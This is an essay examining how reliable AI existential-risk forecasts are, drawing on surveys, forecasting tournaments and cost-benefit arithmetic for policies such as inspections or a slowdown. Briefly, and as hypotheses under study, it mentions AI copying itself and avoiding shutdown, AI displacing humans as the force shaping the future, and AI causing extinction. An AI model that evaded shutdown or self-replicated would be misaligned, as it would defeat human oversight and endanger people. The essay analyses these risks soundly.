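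The pair republished their essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024, though they do not accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead anyone. They say they support most other forecasting about AI. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

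### How far does the reply succeed?

AI Impacts defends its survey on the grounds that policy already rests on guesses and that some people in the field are worried. It treats the 5% as a rough estimate of the kind that should often prompt urgent, more careful analysis rather than action on the exact number.

None of the sceptical arguments undermines the finding that researchers are worried, which holds even if every respondent was guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore aggregate figures from surveys of researchers. That goes too far if the figures are treated as a poll of opinion, but their advice is better supported if the figures are used to estimate the size of the risk. Averaging many guesses removes individual errors but not shared ones, such as any that come from who chooses to enter the field.

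The two sides mostly address different questions about implicit guesses. AI Impacts asks whose guess is better, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Their principle is a reasonable view about who has to justify a law, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

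Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a forecast of their own when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In the discussion of the essay on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. He wrote that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander accepts this, but wants policies that would also help if the risk were high.

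*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities more generally. Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus and had helped run a tournament on existential risk, argues that numbers let us track who has been right about AI. This is true of forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, but not of forecasts about extinction.

### Four months of argument

If the groups' estimates differed because one group had evidence that another lacked, discussion should bring them closer together. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce good shared predictions.

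| Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The superforecasters also gave a 2.1% chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

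Practical problems may have contributed. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another would have preferred calls. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Participants' general outlook seems to have mattered as much as anything specific to AI. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer. In one scenario, AI would accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling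 the planet to make computers run faster.

They say that if we must choose, we should prefer the superforecasters' figure, since subject experts have usually forecast worse than trained forecasters. That advice looks weaker now that the Forecasting Research Institute has found the two groups about equally accurate on the tournament's 38 near-term questions. So far, their records give us no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

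### What the two camps disagree about

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group, recruiting 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The table shows findings from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024).

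| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force that shapes the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

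An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for a million years. The severe harms in the last row also included the death of half of humanity and very low human well-being.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. The sceptics accepted that AI would become very capable, but they thought it would take far longer to surpass humans at everything, would less often develop goals that might lead to extinction, and would have difficulty killing everyone. They were also more confident that society would respond in time.

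The institute found two starting points behind these differences. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to be in a similar position once AI is much more intelligent than they are. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

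The participants then looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds. To see how a crux works, take the institute's example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. The two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

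0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Most of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030, so a few more years of evidence may not settle it.

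The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least partly such a demonstration, so some of them would probably give higher figures today. The gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how divided the whole field is, because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed.

### A catastrophe with a deadline

The MIT study of 272 experts is easier to check, because it asked about harm by late 2030. The experts judged 24 risks on a five-point scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments took no new measures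 against AI risks. The highest estimate in the paper's list of the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

The threshold for these figures is far lower than extinction or disempowerment, so they are less alarming than they look beside the ESPAI's median of 5% or 10%. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is easy to believe for a million deaths but less obvious for a financial loss of $100 billion.

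We can at least test the panel as a whole. If 18 risks have a 10% chance each and the other six have 5%, the expected number of catastrophes is

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

This is a cautious total, because the panel gave every risk a probability above 5% even with some countermeasures in place. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 11%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates, but not conclusive evidence, because the risks overlap and could easily all fail to materialise.

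Scoring individual risks will be harder. Researchers can count deaths, but they may disagree about whether democracy has collapsed or whether AI caused a financial crash. The forecasts also assume that nobody takes new measures, so they no longer apply if governments act. The 10% is a mean of personal beliefs, so a few very high answers can raise it. The paper warns that the figures are not calibrated frequencies and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

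### When a decision depends on the number

One of the sceptical forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. A reader of Hanania says much the same about 2% and 17%, but whether they are right depends on which policy is being considered.

Let p be the risk of catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, f the share of the risk that a policy removes, and C the policy's cost. The expected net benefit is

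p × f × L − C

and the policy is worth its cost if p is greater than C / (f × L).

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 years of today's world economic output, and that each of three policies would cut the risk by a tenth. Inspections of AI companies cost 0.01 years of output, a moderate slowdown costs 0.3 years (including the delay to AI's benefits) and a long halt costs 3 years. The three risks in the table are roughly the superforecasters' median and the median answers to the ESPAI's general question in 2023 and 2024. They refer to somewhat different events, but the example treats them as competing estimates of the same risk.

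| Policy | Net benefit at 0.4% risk | At 5% | At 10% | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | +0.03 years | +0.49 | +0.99 | 0.1% |
| Moderate slowdown | −0.26 years | +0.20 | +0.70 | 3% |
| Long halt | −2.96 years | −2.50 | −2.00 | 30% |

The choice among these three risks does not change the verdict on inspections or the long halt. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure and someone who accepts the ESPAI's can both support the inspections and oppose the halt. They will disagree only about the slowdown, which is worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.4%. The sceptical forecaster's remark is therefore true of inspections but not of the slowdown, whose threshold lies between 1% and 25%.

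Being unsure of the risk is not in itself a reason to do nothing. If we give the three estimates equal weight, the average is 5.1%, and the slowdown passes. If we give the 0.4% estimate three-quarters of the weight and the 10% estimate the rest, the average is 2.8%, and the slowdown narrowly fails. But these weights are guesses too, and anyone who rejects the original estimates has no reason to accept the weights.

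### Where the calculation breaks down

The example assumes that we know how much we would lose from a slowdown and how much of the risk it would remove, but there is no reference class for either. The table shows how high the risk must be for the slowdown to be worthwhile under other assumptions.

| Cost of the slowdown | Removes 2% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 years of output | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
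| 0.3 years | 15% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 50% | 10% | 2% |

These thresholds run from 0.1% to 50%, a wider range than the 0.4% to 10% in dispute. Two people could agree on the risk and still disagree about the slowdown if only one expects rival countries to ignore it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, f is negative, and a higher estimate of the risk makes the slowdown look worse.

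The size of the loss also depends on values. Some people count everyone who might live in the future, which could raise L from 100 years of output to a million or more. The slowdown would then be worthwhile at a risk of 0.0003%, and hardly any evidence could count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation justifies believing in God. But with stakes this large, a tiny chance that the slowdown backfires matters just as much, so the calculation no longer clearly supports it.

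Another problem is that a forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that we would certainly deflect. The risk of extinction would be about 0%, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, six of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

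Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5% without regulation and 0.4% with it, and is 90% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.9%

An opponent of regulation could quote her 0.9% to show that the danger is small, even though she thinks regulation would cut it by more than nine-tenths, from 5% to 0.4%. A government using her forecast needs both of these conditional figures, which cannot be worked out from the 0.9% alone.

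The MIT researchers asked for two forecasts. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" countermeasures, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. "Pragmatic" could describe many policies, so a government can't tell from this result which one to adopt. In a future survey, researchers could ask for the risk with and without a particular policy, such as mandatory inspections.
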